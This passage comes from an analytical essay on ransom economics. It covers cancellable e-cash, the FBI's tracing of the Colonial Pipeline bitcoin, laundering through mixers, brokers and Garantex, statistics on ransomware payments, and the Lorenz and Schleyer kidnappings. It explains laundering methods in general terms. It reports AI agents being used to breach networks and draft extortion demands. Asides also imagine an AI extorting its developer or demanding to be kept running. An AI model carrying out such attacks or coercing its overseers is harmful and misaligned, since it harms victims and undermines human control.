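But the design does not stop the newspaper scheme. Stadler and colleagues imagine a blackmailer who forces a bank customer to withdraw coins for him, so the bank follows its normal procedure and ends up with something the judge can decrypt. Kobayashi would deal with the authorities directly, so he could dictate the procedure. He could post 20 blinded candidates and insist that the bank sign them without opening any others. The resulting coin would pass a shop's checks, but the judge would have nothing to decrypt. Stadler and colleagues admit that a criminal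 could force the bank to sign blindly in this way, and they leave the problem open.

Petersen and Poupard call this attack blindfolding. By their count, two existing systems could withstand it, but only if a trustee, who has the judge's role, took part in every payment once someone had reported an attack. In their own system, customers register pseudonyms with the trustee in advance, and the trustee is needed again only if there is a fraud. Payments under the same pseudonym can be linked to one another, so customers who want full privacy need a new pseudonym for each payment. To hold 100 internet coins, a customer's device needs 9 kilobytes of storage with 20 pseudonyms and 18.7 kilobytes with 100 pseudonyms.

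### Coins that the bank can cancel

All these systems depend on somebody who can lift the anonymity of honest customers as well as kidnappers. *Auditable, Anonymous Electronic Cash* (Sander and Ta-Shma, 1999) proposes a system without such a person. Nobody can trace a payment, not even a judge, but the bank can cancel any coin after issuing it.

Their bank keeps a public list of coins instead of signing them, and a coin is valid only while it is on the list. To withdraw a coin, a customer chooses a secret serial number, scrambles it with a one-way function and gives the result to the bank, which adds it to the list. To pay, the customer gives the shop the serial number and a zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that the customer knows the secret behind some coin on the list without revealing which one. The bank records the serial number so that nobody can spend the coin twice,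 but it cannot match the number to an entry on the list.

A real list would be far too long for every shop to store, so the bank condenses it with a hash function, which turns any two values into one short value. Nobody can feasibly find a different pair that gives the same result. With four coins, a₁ to a₄, the bank combines a₁ and a₂ into b₁, a₃ and a₄ into b₂, and then b₁ and b₂ into R, which it publishes. A shop needs only R. The owner of a₃ can show that it is on the list by recalculating R from a₃, a₄ and b₁, and the zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing any value except R. Sander and Ta-Shma suggest printing R in the New York Times, which would make it hard to pass off a false list as the bank's.

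To cancel a₃, the bank replaces it with a blank and recalculates b₂ and R. The owner of a₃ can no longer get from the coin to the published value, so shops that have the new R will refuse the coin. The other three owners need new values, because their old ones lead to the old R. In a real system, the bank would have to send an update to everyone holding coins. Sander and Ta-Shma accept this because they expect cancellations to be rare, mainly after a bank has given in to blackmail. They describe their system as efficient in theory but not yet practical.

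A kidnapper cannot get around this by dictating a special procedure, because his coins will work only if they are on the public list, and the bank knows which entries it added under threat. The bank could not give him permanent coins even if it wanted to. He also could not demand the bank's secret key and make his own coins, because this bank has no secret key.

So the payer can take the ransom back, but this doesn't help find the kidnapper. The bank knows which entries on its list belong to him and can cancel them, but it can't tell which purchases he has made with them. If he checks the newly published values before he goes shopping, he can avoid being seen in a shop that would turn him away.

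### What a cancellable ransom can buy

Sander and Ta-Shma noticed that a kidnapper who frees his hostage can expect the bank to cancel the coins, leaving him with nothing. The bank knows he expects this, so it sees no point in paying. Sander and Ta-Shma count this as an advantage, because it should discourage both sides from using the system for a ransom.

As a way to prevent kidnappings, the argument is a good one. In the formula for the extortionist's expected gain, certain cancellation reduces the share he keeps to zero. With the invented figures used earlier, even a kidnapper who ran no risk of capture would lose the $20,000 that the attempt cost him, and demanding a larger ransom would not help. He could demand banknotes instead, but then he would be back to arranging a handover, with all the difficulties that Funke had. (Today he could also ask for bitcoin, which no bank can cancel,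 although its ledger is public.)

For a family whose child has been kidnapped, cancellable coins are much worse than cash, because they give the kidnapper a reason to keep the child after he has been paid. A kidnapper with a bag of banknotes gains no more money by keeping the hostage, but one with cancellable coins needs the hostage to stop the bank from cancelling them. Suppose he has received ¥5 million in coins and thinks there is a 90% chance that the bank will cancel them once the baby is home. Releasing the baby would then cost him ¥4.5 million on average.

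The family might have the bank promise not to cancel, but the bank would gain by breaking its word once the victim was released. A reputation for keeping promises could help, and insurers at Lloyd's have a reason to maintain one because they negotiate with kidnappers repeatedly. A bank or police force that wants to deter the next kidnapper would rather be known for cancelling every time. Like a ban on paying ransoms, this may protect future victims, but it puts the current one at greater risk.

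The kidnapper can get around this by holding the hostage until he has spent the money. As long as the bank is afraid to cancel the coins, he can exchange them for gold or jewellery. Sander and Ta-Shma predict that he will end up with worthless coins, but this assumes that he still has them when he frees the hostage. The bank would not notice his purchases, since the system keeps everyone's purchases anonymous. He would have to shop in a hurry while guarding a captive, which is risky, and he might get poor value for his money, but some kidnappers might well accept this. The coins would therefore deter kidnappers less than the prediction suggests, and a family could still use them to buy a hostage's freedom, though probably after a longer wait.

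Cancelling is safest for the payer when the threat is really over, as it is once the hostage is home. An extortionist who has copied a company's files can still publish them after the company takes its money back. (A developer that gives an AI system something under threat and means to withdraw it later has to consider the same possibility.)

Tracing the ransom leaves more room for a deal than cancelling it, as long as the money can still be spent. A kidnapper may think he can spend traceable coins without getting caught, as Hauptmann evidently did, so he can free the hostage and still hope to profit. If the bank has shops refuse the coins as soon as the judge identifies them, tracing has the same effect as cancelling, and a kidnapper who expects this has the same reason to keep the hostage. In Tokyo the police left Kobayashi's card working and waited for him to use it.

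## Cryptocurrency ransoms: Colonial Pipeline and the laundering chain

An extortionist can receive a bitcoin ransom without going anywhere, as with the newspaper ransom that von Solms and Naccache imagined. But bitcoin transfers appear on the blockchain, a permanent public ledger, so anyone who knows where a ransom went can watch where it goes next. Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, paid a bitcoin ransom in May 2021, and the FBI described in a court filing how it followed the coins until it could seize most of them.

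### Following the ransom

A criminal group called DarkSide entered Colonial's network on 29 April, according to Courthouse News, and about a week later an employee found a note demanding cryptocurrency. DarkSide had used ransomware and copied some of the company's data. Colonial shut down part of its operations, reported the attack to the FBI on about 7 May and paid the next day. Colonial also gave the FBI the bitcoin address it had received from the attackers.

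A bitcoin address works like an account number whose balance and history anyone can see, but moving the coins requires the address's private key, which works like a password. An FBI agent looked up the ransom address with a blockchain explorer, a search engine for bitcoin's public ledger, and followed the coins from there. The FBI (2021) listed the transfers in an affidavit asking a judge for permission to seize the money.

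| Date in 2021 | Bitcoin | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | 75.0005 | Colonial's ransom arrives at the first address in two payments |
| 8 May | 75.00034 | Almost all of it moves to a second address |
| 8 May | 74.99998 | Almost all of that moves to a third address |
| 8 May | 63.74999 and 11.24962 | The third address sends the money to two different addresses |
| 9 May | 63.7 | The larger part moves on, leaving about 0.05 behind |
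| 27 May | 69.60422 | The 63.7 and some other coins move to a final address |

The third address had already received 0.00001693 bitcoin from the first, which brought its total to exactly 75. Somebody then split the 75 bitcoin 85 to 15, less small fees. DarkSide let other criminals, known as affiliates, use its ransomware in return for a share of the proceeds. Tom Robinson of Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told CoinDesk (2021) that the coins the FBI seized appeared to be the affiliate's share and that the other 15% had gone to DarkSide.

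The FBI could seize the 63.7 bitcoin because it had the private key for the final address. The agent does not explain in the affidavit how the FBI obtained the key or who made the transfer on 27 May. As Vice pointed out, the warrant placed the property in the Northern District of California, so the FBI may have got the key by searching a business there. If so, other gangs could protect themselves by keeping their keys elsewhere. A more general method of obtaining keys would worry them much more.

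The seizure took place on 7 June, 30 days after the payment. Without the key, the FBI could have tracked the coins for years but not seized them. The affidavit names no suspect, whereas in the Lindbergh case police found the kidnapper but most of the money was gone.

### Most of the coins but half the dollars

The FBI recovered 63.7 of the 75.0005 bitcoin Colonial paid, or 85%. It valued the ransom at about $4.3 million on the day of the payment, or roughly $57,300 a coin. The price had fallen by the day of the seizure, and Courthouse News put the recovered coins at $2.3 million, or about $36,100 each. So the FBI recovered about 53% of the ransom's original dollar value.

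That leaves $2 million unaccounted for. The 11.3 missing coins had been worth about $650,000 when Colonial paid. The extortionists did not get the other $1.35 million or so, which was lost because the 63.7 recovered coins fell in value. If the price had risen instead, the government could have kept the gain, since the courts treat an increase in the value of criminal proceeds as part of what it may seize.

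The seizure hurt the affiliate more than DarkSide, which neither percentage shows. The affiliate lost nearly everything, apart from the 0.05 bitcoin left behind on 9 May. DarkSide's 11.25 bitcoin had gone to another address, and the FBI did not report seizing them. In the formula for the expected gain, the share kept, k, was therefore close to 0 for the affiliate and might have been close to 1 for DarkSide. DarkSide had supplied the ransomware and could supply it again.

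### Which addresses belong together

The ledger contains addresses but no names, and one person can create thousands of addresses. Investigators therefore try to work out which addresses have the same owner, a process called clustering.

The most common method relies on how people spend bitcoin. Suppose an extortionist has 3 bitcoin at address A and 4 at address B, and wants to send someone 6. His software combines coins from both addresses in one transaction, which he can make only if he has both private keys. An observer can infer that A and B belong to the same person. If he later combines coins from B and C, the observer can infer that C is his too. If he withdrew coins from an exchange to C, the exchange may have his name and passport on file, which would identify the owner of all three addresses.

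The extortionist in this example puts in 7 bitcoin to pay 6. The remaining bitcoin, less a fee, goes back to him as change, usually at a new address. If investigators can tell which output is the change, they can add that address to the group. In the Colonial case, the change was easy to identify on 9 May because one output was exactly 63.7 bitcoin and the other went back to the sending address.

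The explorer the FBI agent used had grouped the address holding the 63.7 bitcoin with at least 23 others in a single wallet, the software that stores a user's addresses and keys. On 27 May, coins from this group moved together. They totaled 5.9 bitcoin more than the ransom money, so the wallet's owner probably had other income.

Clustering can also mislead. Privacy-minded users sometimes join strangers in a single transaction, which makes it look as if one person owned all the coins. An exchange pools its customers' deposits, so the addresses in its cluster belong to the exchange, and only its internal records connect a deposit to a withdrawal. An analyst who overlooks either possibility may attribute a ransom to someone uninvolved.

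The way criminals launder ransoms can also help identify them. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, a 2026 report by Chainalysis, which sells tracing tools, compares the laundering routes used for the ten biggest types of ransomware in 2025. The routes differ enough to help tell groups apart even when their software is similar, and they can reveal a criminal who works with several groups.

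### From a wallet to spendable money

An affiliate who has received his share still has to turn it into something he can spend. The closest equivalent to the bank in the Tokyo case is an exchange that checks its customers' identities. If he sends his bitcoin directly there, he can sell it within minutes, but the exchange will know who he is. It also controls the coins he deposits, so it can freeze them if its software identifies them as a ransom.

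The affiliate may first use a mixer to avoid being recognised. A mixer is a service that pools coins from many people and pays each of them out of the pool at a new address. If ten customers put in one bitcoin each, an observer who sees ten payments come out has a one-in-ten chance of guessing which belongs to a given customer. A large ransom is harder to hide. If the affiliate puts in 63.7 bitcoin and the other customers put in 20 between them, about three-quarters of what comes out is his. He can use a bigger mixer or spread his deposits over several months, but then he has to wait for his money and trust the operator not to steal it. Governments can sanction a mixer, which makes it illegal for their citizens to do business with it, or seize its servers and any records the operator kept.

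Criminals can also cash out through a broker, who takes the bitcoin, pays them in cash or by bank transfer, and sells the coins through the broker's own account at a large exchange. The exchange then knows who the broker is but may not know who the broker's clients are. The US Treasury sanctioned one such business, Suex, in September 2021. Exchanges that want to keep dealing in dollars have a strong reason to close a sanctioned broker's account.

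Some exchanges help criminals launder ransoms. The US Treasury sanctioned the Russian exchange Garantex in April 2022, partly over money from ransomware, but Garantex kept operating for almost three years. American prosecutors say it moved its working wallets to new addresses every day so that other exchanges could not recognise and block them. This was a direct response to clustering, since it made any list of known addresses out of date within a day.

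In March 2025 American, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's websites and servers, and the United States froze more than $26 million. Tether, which issues a digital coin worth one dollar, also blocked wallets belonging to the exchange. Indian police arrested one of its administrators that month. Prosecutors estimated that Garantex had handled at least $96 billion since 2019, so the frozen sum was less than 0.03% of that. In August the Treasury sanctioned a successor, Grinex, to which Garantex had moved customers and funds.

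Tether could block those wallets because it can stop its own coins from moving, wherever they are. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do that. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) notes that issuers like Tether often freeze coins linked to crime and that ransomware gangs still mostly use bitcoin. Although everyone can follow bitcoin's movements, gangs have a reason to accept it, because nobody can freeze it until it reaches a business that holds it for them.

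### Gift cards and a food delivery

A criminal can also spend his coins without using an exchange. In September 2025 American prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Thalha Jubair, a 19-year-old from London. According to the Justice Department's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*, they accused him of belonging to Scattered Spider, a group whose victims had paid at least $115 million in ransoms. Parts of the ransoms from at least five victims had gone to wallets on a server he allegedly controlled.

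The Record's *DOJ*, a news story about the complaint, explains how investigators connected the server to Jubair. Somebody had used cryptocurrency from one of the wallets to buy two gift cards for a food-delivery company. The company's records showed that the cards were used to pay for a delivery to his apartment complex on 13 May 2024. Somebody had also used cryptocurrency from the wallet to buy gift cards for gaming accounts, which led investigators to an account in his name.

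The delivery address served the same purpose as the licence number in the Lindbergh case. The delivery company could not know that a meal was connected to extortion, but it had an address that investigators could request later. The gift cards probably looked like a safe way to spend the money because the card seller did not need to know where the food was going.

Spending the money does not seem to have started the investigation. An apartment complex has many residents, and prosecutors also relied on Telegram messages, his home internet connection and a witness who picked out his photograph. British police arrested him on 16 September in a separate investigation into an attack on Transport for London. He pleaded guilty in that case, and a court jailed him for five and a half years in July 2026. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Cyberhackers who targeted TfL jailed for more than five years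 each* adds that the evidence linking him to that attack came from overseas. The purchases helped to identify him, but it would go too far to say they got him arrested. The American complaint remains an allegation.

The server seizure in July 2024 had gone less smoothly than the one in the Colonial case. While investigators were taking cryptocurrency worth about $36 million, Jubair allegedly moved another $8.4 million to a different wallet. A private key can exist in several copies, so police who seize a criminal's server have to transfer the coins before he does.

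### What victims paid in 2025

Chainalysis estimates that victims paid ransomware gangs about $820 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, 8% less than in 2024. The gangs claimed to have attacked 50% more victims, but the share of victims who paid may have fallen to a record low of 28%.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate of total payments | $813 million | $820 million |
| Later estimate | $892 million | Possibly $900 million or more |
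| Median payment | $12,738 | $59,556 |
| Share of victims who paid | 63.8% | 28% |

The 8% fall comes from comparing the first estimate for 2025 with the later one for 2024. Estimates tend to grow as analysts identify more of the gangs' addresses. The first estimate for 2025 was about 1% higher than the first for 2024, and the later estimate would also be about 1% higher if it reached $900 million. So payments probably did not fall much in 2025, if they fell at all. The real drop came in 2024, from about $1.25 billion in 2023.

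The payment rate is even less certain. The 2024 figure comes from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, which also gives 78.9% for 2022 and 72.2% for 2023. If the rate really fell from 63.8% to 28% while the number of victims grew by half, the number who paid fell by about a third. Since the total barely changed, the average payment must then have risen by around 40%. The median could have risen much more if many small payments disappeared.

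But the count of victims relies on websites where gangs name the organisations they say they have attacked. Gangs have an incentive to exaggerate, and the security company Arete told Chainalysis that several had reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. Suppose 40 out of 100 real victims pay. If gangs add 40 invented victims to their lists, the payment rate appears to drop from 40% to about 29%, even though the same number of victims paid. Some of the fall is probably real, since Google Cloud reports that the security company Coveware also found a record-low payment rate in the last quarter of 2025.

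### How much credit tracing deserves

Tracing, backups and refusal to pay should affect these figures differently. A company that can restore its files from a backup has less reason to pay, which lowers p, the chance of payment. Tracing and seizures mainly lower k and raise d, the chance of capture, but they give a company with locked files no new reason to refuse.

The number of claimed attacks went up, whereas gangs would probably attack less often if tracing were the main cause. Even allowing for exaggeration, the increase fits better with more victims refusing to pay and gangs attacking more companies to make up for it. Arete credits better backups and software that detects intruders before they can finish. Corsin Camichel, whose company eCrime.ch collects the claims, also sees gangs turning to smaller companies because they believe these pay faster.

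Tracing more plausibly explains some of the fall in 2024. According to CoinDesk (2025), Chainalysis thought police action against laundering services had left criminals unsure where they could safely put their money. A gang that leaves its bitcoin untouched for this reason cannot yet spend the ransom, and some members may decide the work is no longer worthwhile. A Chainalysis analyst warned at the time that the big attacks could easily resume.

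Police action can also make victims less willing to pay. A company may break the law by paying a sanctioned group, and a gang's promise to delete stolen files looks even less reliable once police have taken over its servers. Chainalysis, which has a commercial interest because it sells tracing tools, lists regulatory scrutiny, better responses to attacks and international police operations among the causes of the decline, but does not estimate how much each contributed. The available evidence suggests that backups and refusal account for most of the fall in the payment rate and that tracing deserves some credit for making laundering harder, but no published figure separates their effects.

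Payment totals are also a flawed measure of tracing because Chainalysis can count only ransoms sent to addresses it has connected with extortion. If gangs became much better at hiding, its total would fall, and the drop would look like a success.

### Cheap attacks and safe countries

Ransomware gangs often buy a network's login details from an access broker, a criminal who has already broken in. Chainalysis put the average price at $439 in early 2026, down from $1,427 three years earlier. Access brokers received at least $14 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, less than 2% of what ransomware victims paid.

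At that price, seizures alone would have to be extremely effective to make the crime unprofitable. Suppose a gang buys access for $439 and has a 28% chance of receiving the median ransom of $59,556. Before laundering, it can expect about $16,700 per victim. It could lose 97% of every ransom to seizures and fees and still cover the price of access. The real threshold would be lower, because this calculation leaves out wages, software and failed attacks.

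A small risk of prison would deter a gang much more. If the gang keeps 70% of each ransom it receives, and a member's capture would cost it the $2 million assumed in the earlier examples, a 2% chance of capture per ransom would wipe out the expected gain. But a gang in a country that protects it may face almost no risk of capture, even if foreign investigators know its members' names. American officials linked DarkSide to Russia, where the FBI could not make arrests, even though it could seize bitcoin in California.

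Governments and police have also targeted the businesses that gangs rely on. In 2025 the US government sanctioned Zservers and Aeza Group, which rented servers to criminals and ignored complaints. That May, police seized servers used to install malicious software on victims' computers, as part of an international operation called Endgame. These measures raise a gang's costs even if nobody finds its members or its money. Chainalysis acknowledges that they have not drastically reduced the number of attacks, and some analysts now count as many as 85 active extortion groups.

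### Privacy coins and laundering networks

Gangs that want to avoid bitcoin's public ledger can ask for a privacy coin such as Monero. Its ledger hides the sender, the recipient and the amount, so an investigator who knows the ransom address cannot follow the money as the FBI did in the Colonial case. Some gangs dislike tracing enough to offer discounts to victims who pay in Monero. But Monero is harder than bitcoin to buy and sell in large amounts. A company that urgently needs several million dollars' worth may struggle to buy it, and the extortionist may struggle to sell it. This probably helps explain why most ransoms are still in bitcoin.

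The growth of professional launderers may be a bigger problem. Chainalysis estimates that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, about a fifth of the more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency laundered that year. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), these networks had almost 1,800 active wallets in 2025, although they had started with very few only some years earlier.

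In one common arrangement, the network matches two customers. A criminal in London has bitcoin and wants pounds, while somebody else has cash in London and wants to move its value abroad unnoticed. The network gives the cash to the first and the bitcoin to the second, and takes a fee from both. No bank transfer connects the two customers. Investigators can follow the bitcoin to its new owner, but that person may know nothing about the ransom, and the extortionist now has banknotes whose serial numbers nobody has recorded.

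Ransoms are a small part of this business. At $44 million a day, these networks could launder a year's ransomware payments in less than three weeks. The networks' size is uncertain. The Senate Banking Committee cites an estimate from TRM, another tracing company, that they processed more than $100 billion, six times the Chainalysis figure. Two companies reading the same public ledgers can disagree by that much because each has to decide which addresses belong to the networks.

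A launderer still gives investigators leads, because he has to meet customers or move cash, and his arrest may expose many customers at once. He will also charge for that risk, but an extortionist who can pay the fee no longer has to deal with an exchange himself.

### When an AI carries out the attack

Artificial intelligence has made the earlier stages of this crime easier. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including hospitals, emergency services and government bodies. The tool found weak points in their networks, collected passwords and copied confidential files. The criminal then threatened to publish the files rather than locking them.

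Claude, the model behind the tool, also studied the victims' financial records to suggest how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The demands were usually between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, and occasionally higher. The Mexican kidnappers had to haggle, whereas this criminal could base each demand on the victim's accounts. Claude also drew up a "profit plan" for each victim, with alternatives such as selling the data or blackmailing individual donors.

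Every option ended with somebody paying the criminal, who would then have had the same trouble turning bitcoin into money as DarkSide's affiliate had. Anthropic does not report whether any victim paid. It banned the accounts involved and shared technical details with other organisations. An AI provider can thus be an outside observer of the attack itself, before there is any ransom to trace, unless the criminals run a model on their own computers.

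In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported an attack in which an AI agent did even more of the work. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called it "agentic ransomware". ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* reports that a person set up the equipment, supplied the first login details and chose the victim. The agent then moved through the network on its own and locked a database. When one login failed, it found a working alternative in 31 seconds.

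The agent was far less competent at extortion. It generated a random key to encrypt the files but did not save it, so the victim could not have recovered them even by paying. The ransom note also gave a bitcoin address that often appears as an example in online tutorials. Hindustan Times' *World’s first agentic AI ransomware attack, and an unchartered territory* quotes two explanations from Clark. The model may have reproduced the address from its training data, in which case any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator may have controlled the address and given it to the agent.

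The first explanation seems more likely, given the lost encryption key, and it would mean that the extortionist forgot to set up a way to be paid. Other criminals have had similar trouble. Lawfare reports that two hackers who broke into companies with the help of AI, one of whom attacked at least 14, both struggled to turn their access into cash.

Future attacks may avoid these failures. A competent operator can give the agent a working address and tell it to save the key, and an agent might eventually manage the mixing and the transfers between wallets too. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that the operator in this case returned to the same server later in July with software aimed at about 180 file types, many of them used to store AI models. Losing a trained model could be very expensive for a company with no backup, so it might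 pay a large ransom.

In the expected-gain formula, automation lowers C, the cost of an attempt, and lets one person make many more attempts. It may also raise R if an AI is good at judging what a victim can afford. It does little to reduce the risk of selling the bitcoin or spending the proceeds, because the extortionist still has to find an exchange, a launderer or a merchant that will accept them.

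## Demands for prisoners instead of money: the Lorenz and Schleyer kidnappings

Some kidnappers demand the release of prisoners instead of money. The government carries out the release itself, so the kidnappers don't have to go anywhere to collect. In 1975 West Germany freed five prisoners to save Peter Lorenz, a West Berlin politician, who came home unharmed. In 1977 it refused to free eleven in exchange for Hanns Martin Schleyer, the president of the employers' association, and his kidnappers killed him.

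### The exchange for Peter Lorenz

Lorenz led the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) in West Berlin and was running for mayor. On 27 February 1975, three days before the election, members of an armed left-wing group called the June 2 Movement blocked his car with a lorry, knocked down his driver and drove off with him. The next morning, a news agency received a letter from them with two photographs of Lorenz. The historian Dahlke, in *Nur eingeschränkte Krisenbereitschaft*, used government files to reconstruct what followed, and he lists four demands:

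- the release, within 24 hours, of people arrested at a protest over the death of a prisoner on hunger strike
- the release of six named prisoners within 72 hours, with DM20,000 for each and a Boeing 707 to fly them out of the country, accompanied by Heinrich Albertz, a pastor and former mayor of West Berlin
- the publication of the letter in all major newspapers at the CDU's expense
- an end to police checks, searches and arrests.

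One of the six, Horst Mahler, announced on television that he did not want to be freed this way. The other five left with DM120,000 between them, including his share, and the kidnappers received none of the money.

| Step | Who carried it out | How the kidnappers could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: two demonstrators leave prison | West Berlin authorities | Journalists accompanied the pair |
| 2–3 March: the five prisoners gather in Frankfurt | Officials from several German states | The prisoners spoke on television at about 4 a.m. |
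| 3 March: the five fly out with Albertz | Lufthansa, at the government's expense | News reports followed the flight |
| 4 March: South Yemen lets them stay | Albertz and German diplomats, with help from the British embassy | Albertz read out a coded message on television |

The last step was the hardest for the kidnappers to check from a cellar in Berlin, because the government could have staged a broadcast. So one of the prisoners, Ina Siepmann, had a code phrase. Once South Yemen had admitted the group, she wrote a message containing the words "a day as lovely as today". Albertz flew home and read it out that evening. The interior ministry had learned the phrase that morning, but the prisoners were already free by then, so the government had little left to fake.

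The police also had to be sure who was writing to them, since another group had claimed the kidnapping before the first letter arrived. They asked the kidnappers to include details that hardly anyone but Lorenz could know, such as where his wife's watch came from. The two sides never met or spoke directly. The police broadcast their messages on radio and television, and the kidnappers replied with letters and a tape, and left one message under the doormat of another man named Peter Lorenz.

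### Officials try to arrange a meeting

Police dealing with Arno Funke at least had a railway line or a grit box to watch. In the Lorenz case, the interior ministry judged its options by whether they would bring officers within reach of the kidnappers. It thought the worst possible option was the one the kidnappers had chosen, in which the prisoners would fly out while Lorenz and his captors stayed hidden.

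Officials wanted a step-by-step exchange instead, with each concession bringing more information or direct contact. They also considered leaking a false story that the Western Allies would not provide an aircraft, hoping the kidnappers would change their plans in a hurry and make a mistake. In effect, they were trying to add the handover that the demand lacked. The kidnappers did not cooperate, and as Dahlke points out, the police had nothing to offer except the concessions the kidnappers had already demanded.

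The prisoners were the only people within reach who might know something about the kidnappers, so officials bugged the cell in Frankfurt where the prisoners were waiting. Albertz asked an official whether there were microphones in the cell, and the man said no without looking him in the eye. Albertz later heard that the recordings were useless because a radio had been playing. He didn't believe this, because the prisoners had switched the radio on only briefly for the hourly news.

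The ministry wrote in its review that neither the kidnappers nor their victim had come into the open at any stage when police could have intervened. It presumably meant during the negotiations, because the kidnappers did come into the open to seize Lorenz and again to release him.

### How the kidnappers exposed themselves

The kidnappers held Lorenz in a soundproofed cellar beneath a second-hand clothes shop that they had been running for several months. According to The Berliner's *Berlin's missing mayor*, the CDU's local office was across the street and a large police compound was just up the road. The kidnappers had to guard Lorenz and bring him newspapers. Afterwards they had to get rid of the soundproofing, which they stuffed into rubbish bags and scattered around the city. They had also left his damaged car in an underground garage. His driver had seen some of them, though he identified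 the wrong woman from a photograph.

Late on 4 March the kidnappers drove Lorenz to a park with his eyes covered and gave him three coins for a payphone. Nobody else knew which park they would use, so police could not wait for them there. Lorenz rang his wife at about midnight, and the manhunt began less than half an hour later. The police had held back until then, partly because the kidnappers had threatened to kill him. By the border police's count, officers made 157 temporary arrests and checked about 3,000 vehicles.

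All the kidnappers were under arrest within six months, according to The Berliner, though it took eight months to find the cellar. In 1980, after a trial with nearly 400 witnesses and experts, a court sentenced six people to as much as 15 years in prison, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Six W. German extremists sentenced for kidnapping*. Neither Dahlke nor The Berliner reports that the freed prisoners or their money led to any of the arrests.

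So the kidnappers ran a large risk of capture even though they had nothing to collect. In the expected-gain formula, that risk belongs in C, the cost of the attempt, rather than in d, because kidnappers bear it even if the payer refuses. An AI that demanded to be left running would also have nothing to collect, but unlike the kidnappers, it would not need a place to hide a hostage.

### Taking the concession back

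The kidnappers had worn masks around Lorenz, but everyone knew who the freed prisoners were. The authorities had their names and photographs, journalists followed them in Aden, the capital of South Yemen, and a German detective travelled there to look into their situation. The freed prisoners were easy to trace, but tracing them did not lead to the kidnappers.

While the exchange was under way, the government's spokesman said that Bonn would request the prisoners' extradition as soon as they were free. Helmut Kohl, the CDU's national leader and a friend of Lorenz, hurriedly contacted the justice minister because he feared that the kidnappers would hear this and kill Lorenz. The minister asked his staff to draft a denial. A ransom paid in electronic coins that a bank can cancel puts a hostage at risk in the same way.

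South Yemen would not admit the prisoners without a formal request from the West German government, partly to protect itself against later complaints. Bonn did not want to request political asylum for people it regarded as criminals, so it asked for "unrestricted residence" instead. That request made it harder for Bonn to demand the prisoners back.

After Lorenz was safe, the foreign ministry considered a request to extradite the freed prisoners hopeless. West Berlin's mayor, Klaus Schütz, wanted to keep the promise to the kidnappers, probably because he feared reprisals, but the other German states insisted on making a request on principle. The government eventually issued a worldwide search notice that left out Yemen, so police could pursue the prisoners if they went anywhere else.

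| Freed prisoner | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Rolf Pohle | Police arrested him in Athens in July 1976, and Greece extradited him that October |
| Verena Becker | Police arrested her in West Germany in May 1977 after a shoot-out |
| Gabriele Kröcher-Tiedemann | Swiss police arrested her in 1977 after she shot two officers. She is also widely believed to have taken part in the attack on oil ministers in Vienna in 1975 |
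| Rolf Heißler | Police arrested him in 1979. A former accomplice later named him as one of two men responsible for killing Schleyer |
| Ina Siepmann | Police never recaptured her, and she is believed to have died in Lebanon in 1982 |

Four of the five therefore went back to prison, after being free for between 16 months and just over four years. West Germany needed other countries' help to get them back. Greek police arrested Pohle at Interpol's request, according to Papers Past's *Cable briefs*, but Greek courts at first refused to hand him over. Stammheim-Prozess' *61. Verhandlungstag* (2021) describes a public campaign under the slogan "Don't hand Pohle over to the Nazis!" and a hearing before Greece's highest court. If he had stayed in South Yemen, he might never have gone back to prison.

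At least three of the five released prisoners returned to violence before police caught them. A payer who recovers most of a money ransom is nearly back where he started, but locking up Kröcher-Tiedemann again did not undo the harm to the two officers she had shot. Police recaptured most of the prisoners, but some of the damage the release allowed was permanent, including Schleyer's death if the accusation against Heißler is true.

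### The refusal to exchange Hanns Martin Schleyer

On 5 September 1977 the Red Army Faction (RAF), a larger and more dogmatic left-wing armed group, ambushed Schleyer's car in Cologne and killed his driver and three police officers. The group demanded the release of eleven named prisoners and safe passage out of West Germany, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 16 October 1977* (1977).

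As in the Lorenz case, the kidnappers sent their messages to the media and had to show that they held the hostage. The documents on the Social History Portal include a tape from 7 September on which Schleyer answers police questions about family details, such as his late sister's nickname for her husband. According to *Die Entführung Hanns-Martin Schleyers und der terroristische Bilderkampf* (Klonk, 2008), the RAF also sent three videos of him to newspapers and news agencies, hoping that television would show them.

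This time the government stalled while the police searched for Schleyer, and they nearly found him. The RAF was keeping him in a high-rise flat in Erftstadt, near Cologne. Several local officers suspected the building, and one rang the bell of the right flat. But the central crisis staff did not follow up the lead, and the kidnappers later moved him abroad.

Schleyer spent 43 days in captivity, compared with six for Lorenz. If police had a 1% chance of finding a hideout on any given day (an invented figure), they would have a 6% chance of finding it within six days and a 35% chance within 43. By delaying, a government gives the police more time to find the hideout, even when there is no ransom to follow, but it also prolongs the danger to the hostage.

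On 13 October four Palestinian hijackers seized a Lufthansa aircraft with 86 passengers and five crew to support the RAF's demands. They killed the captain in Aden and flew on to Mogadishu in Somalia. They had no ransom to collect either, but everyone knew where they were. On 18 October a West German police unit stormed the aircraft, killing three hijackers and freeing the remaining hostages unharmed, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Ankunft der GSG 9 auf dem Flughafen Köln/Bonn (18. Oktober 1977)* and a film transcript from the same collection. Three of the RAF's leaders died in prison after the news reached them, and Schleyer's kidnappers then shot him.

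### Why the government gave in once and refused once

Neither demand involved a handover, so the lack of one cannot explain why the government gave in to Lorenz's kidnappers in 1975 and refused Schleyer's in 1977. The prisoners they asked for were very different. The 1975 list left out the RAF's core members, which surprised the interior minister, while the 1977 list included Andreas Baader, one of the group's founders. Schleyer's kidnappers had also killed four people when they seized him, whereas Lorenz's had killed nobody.

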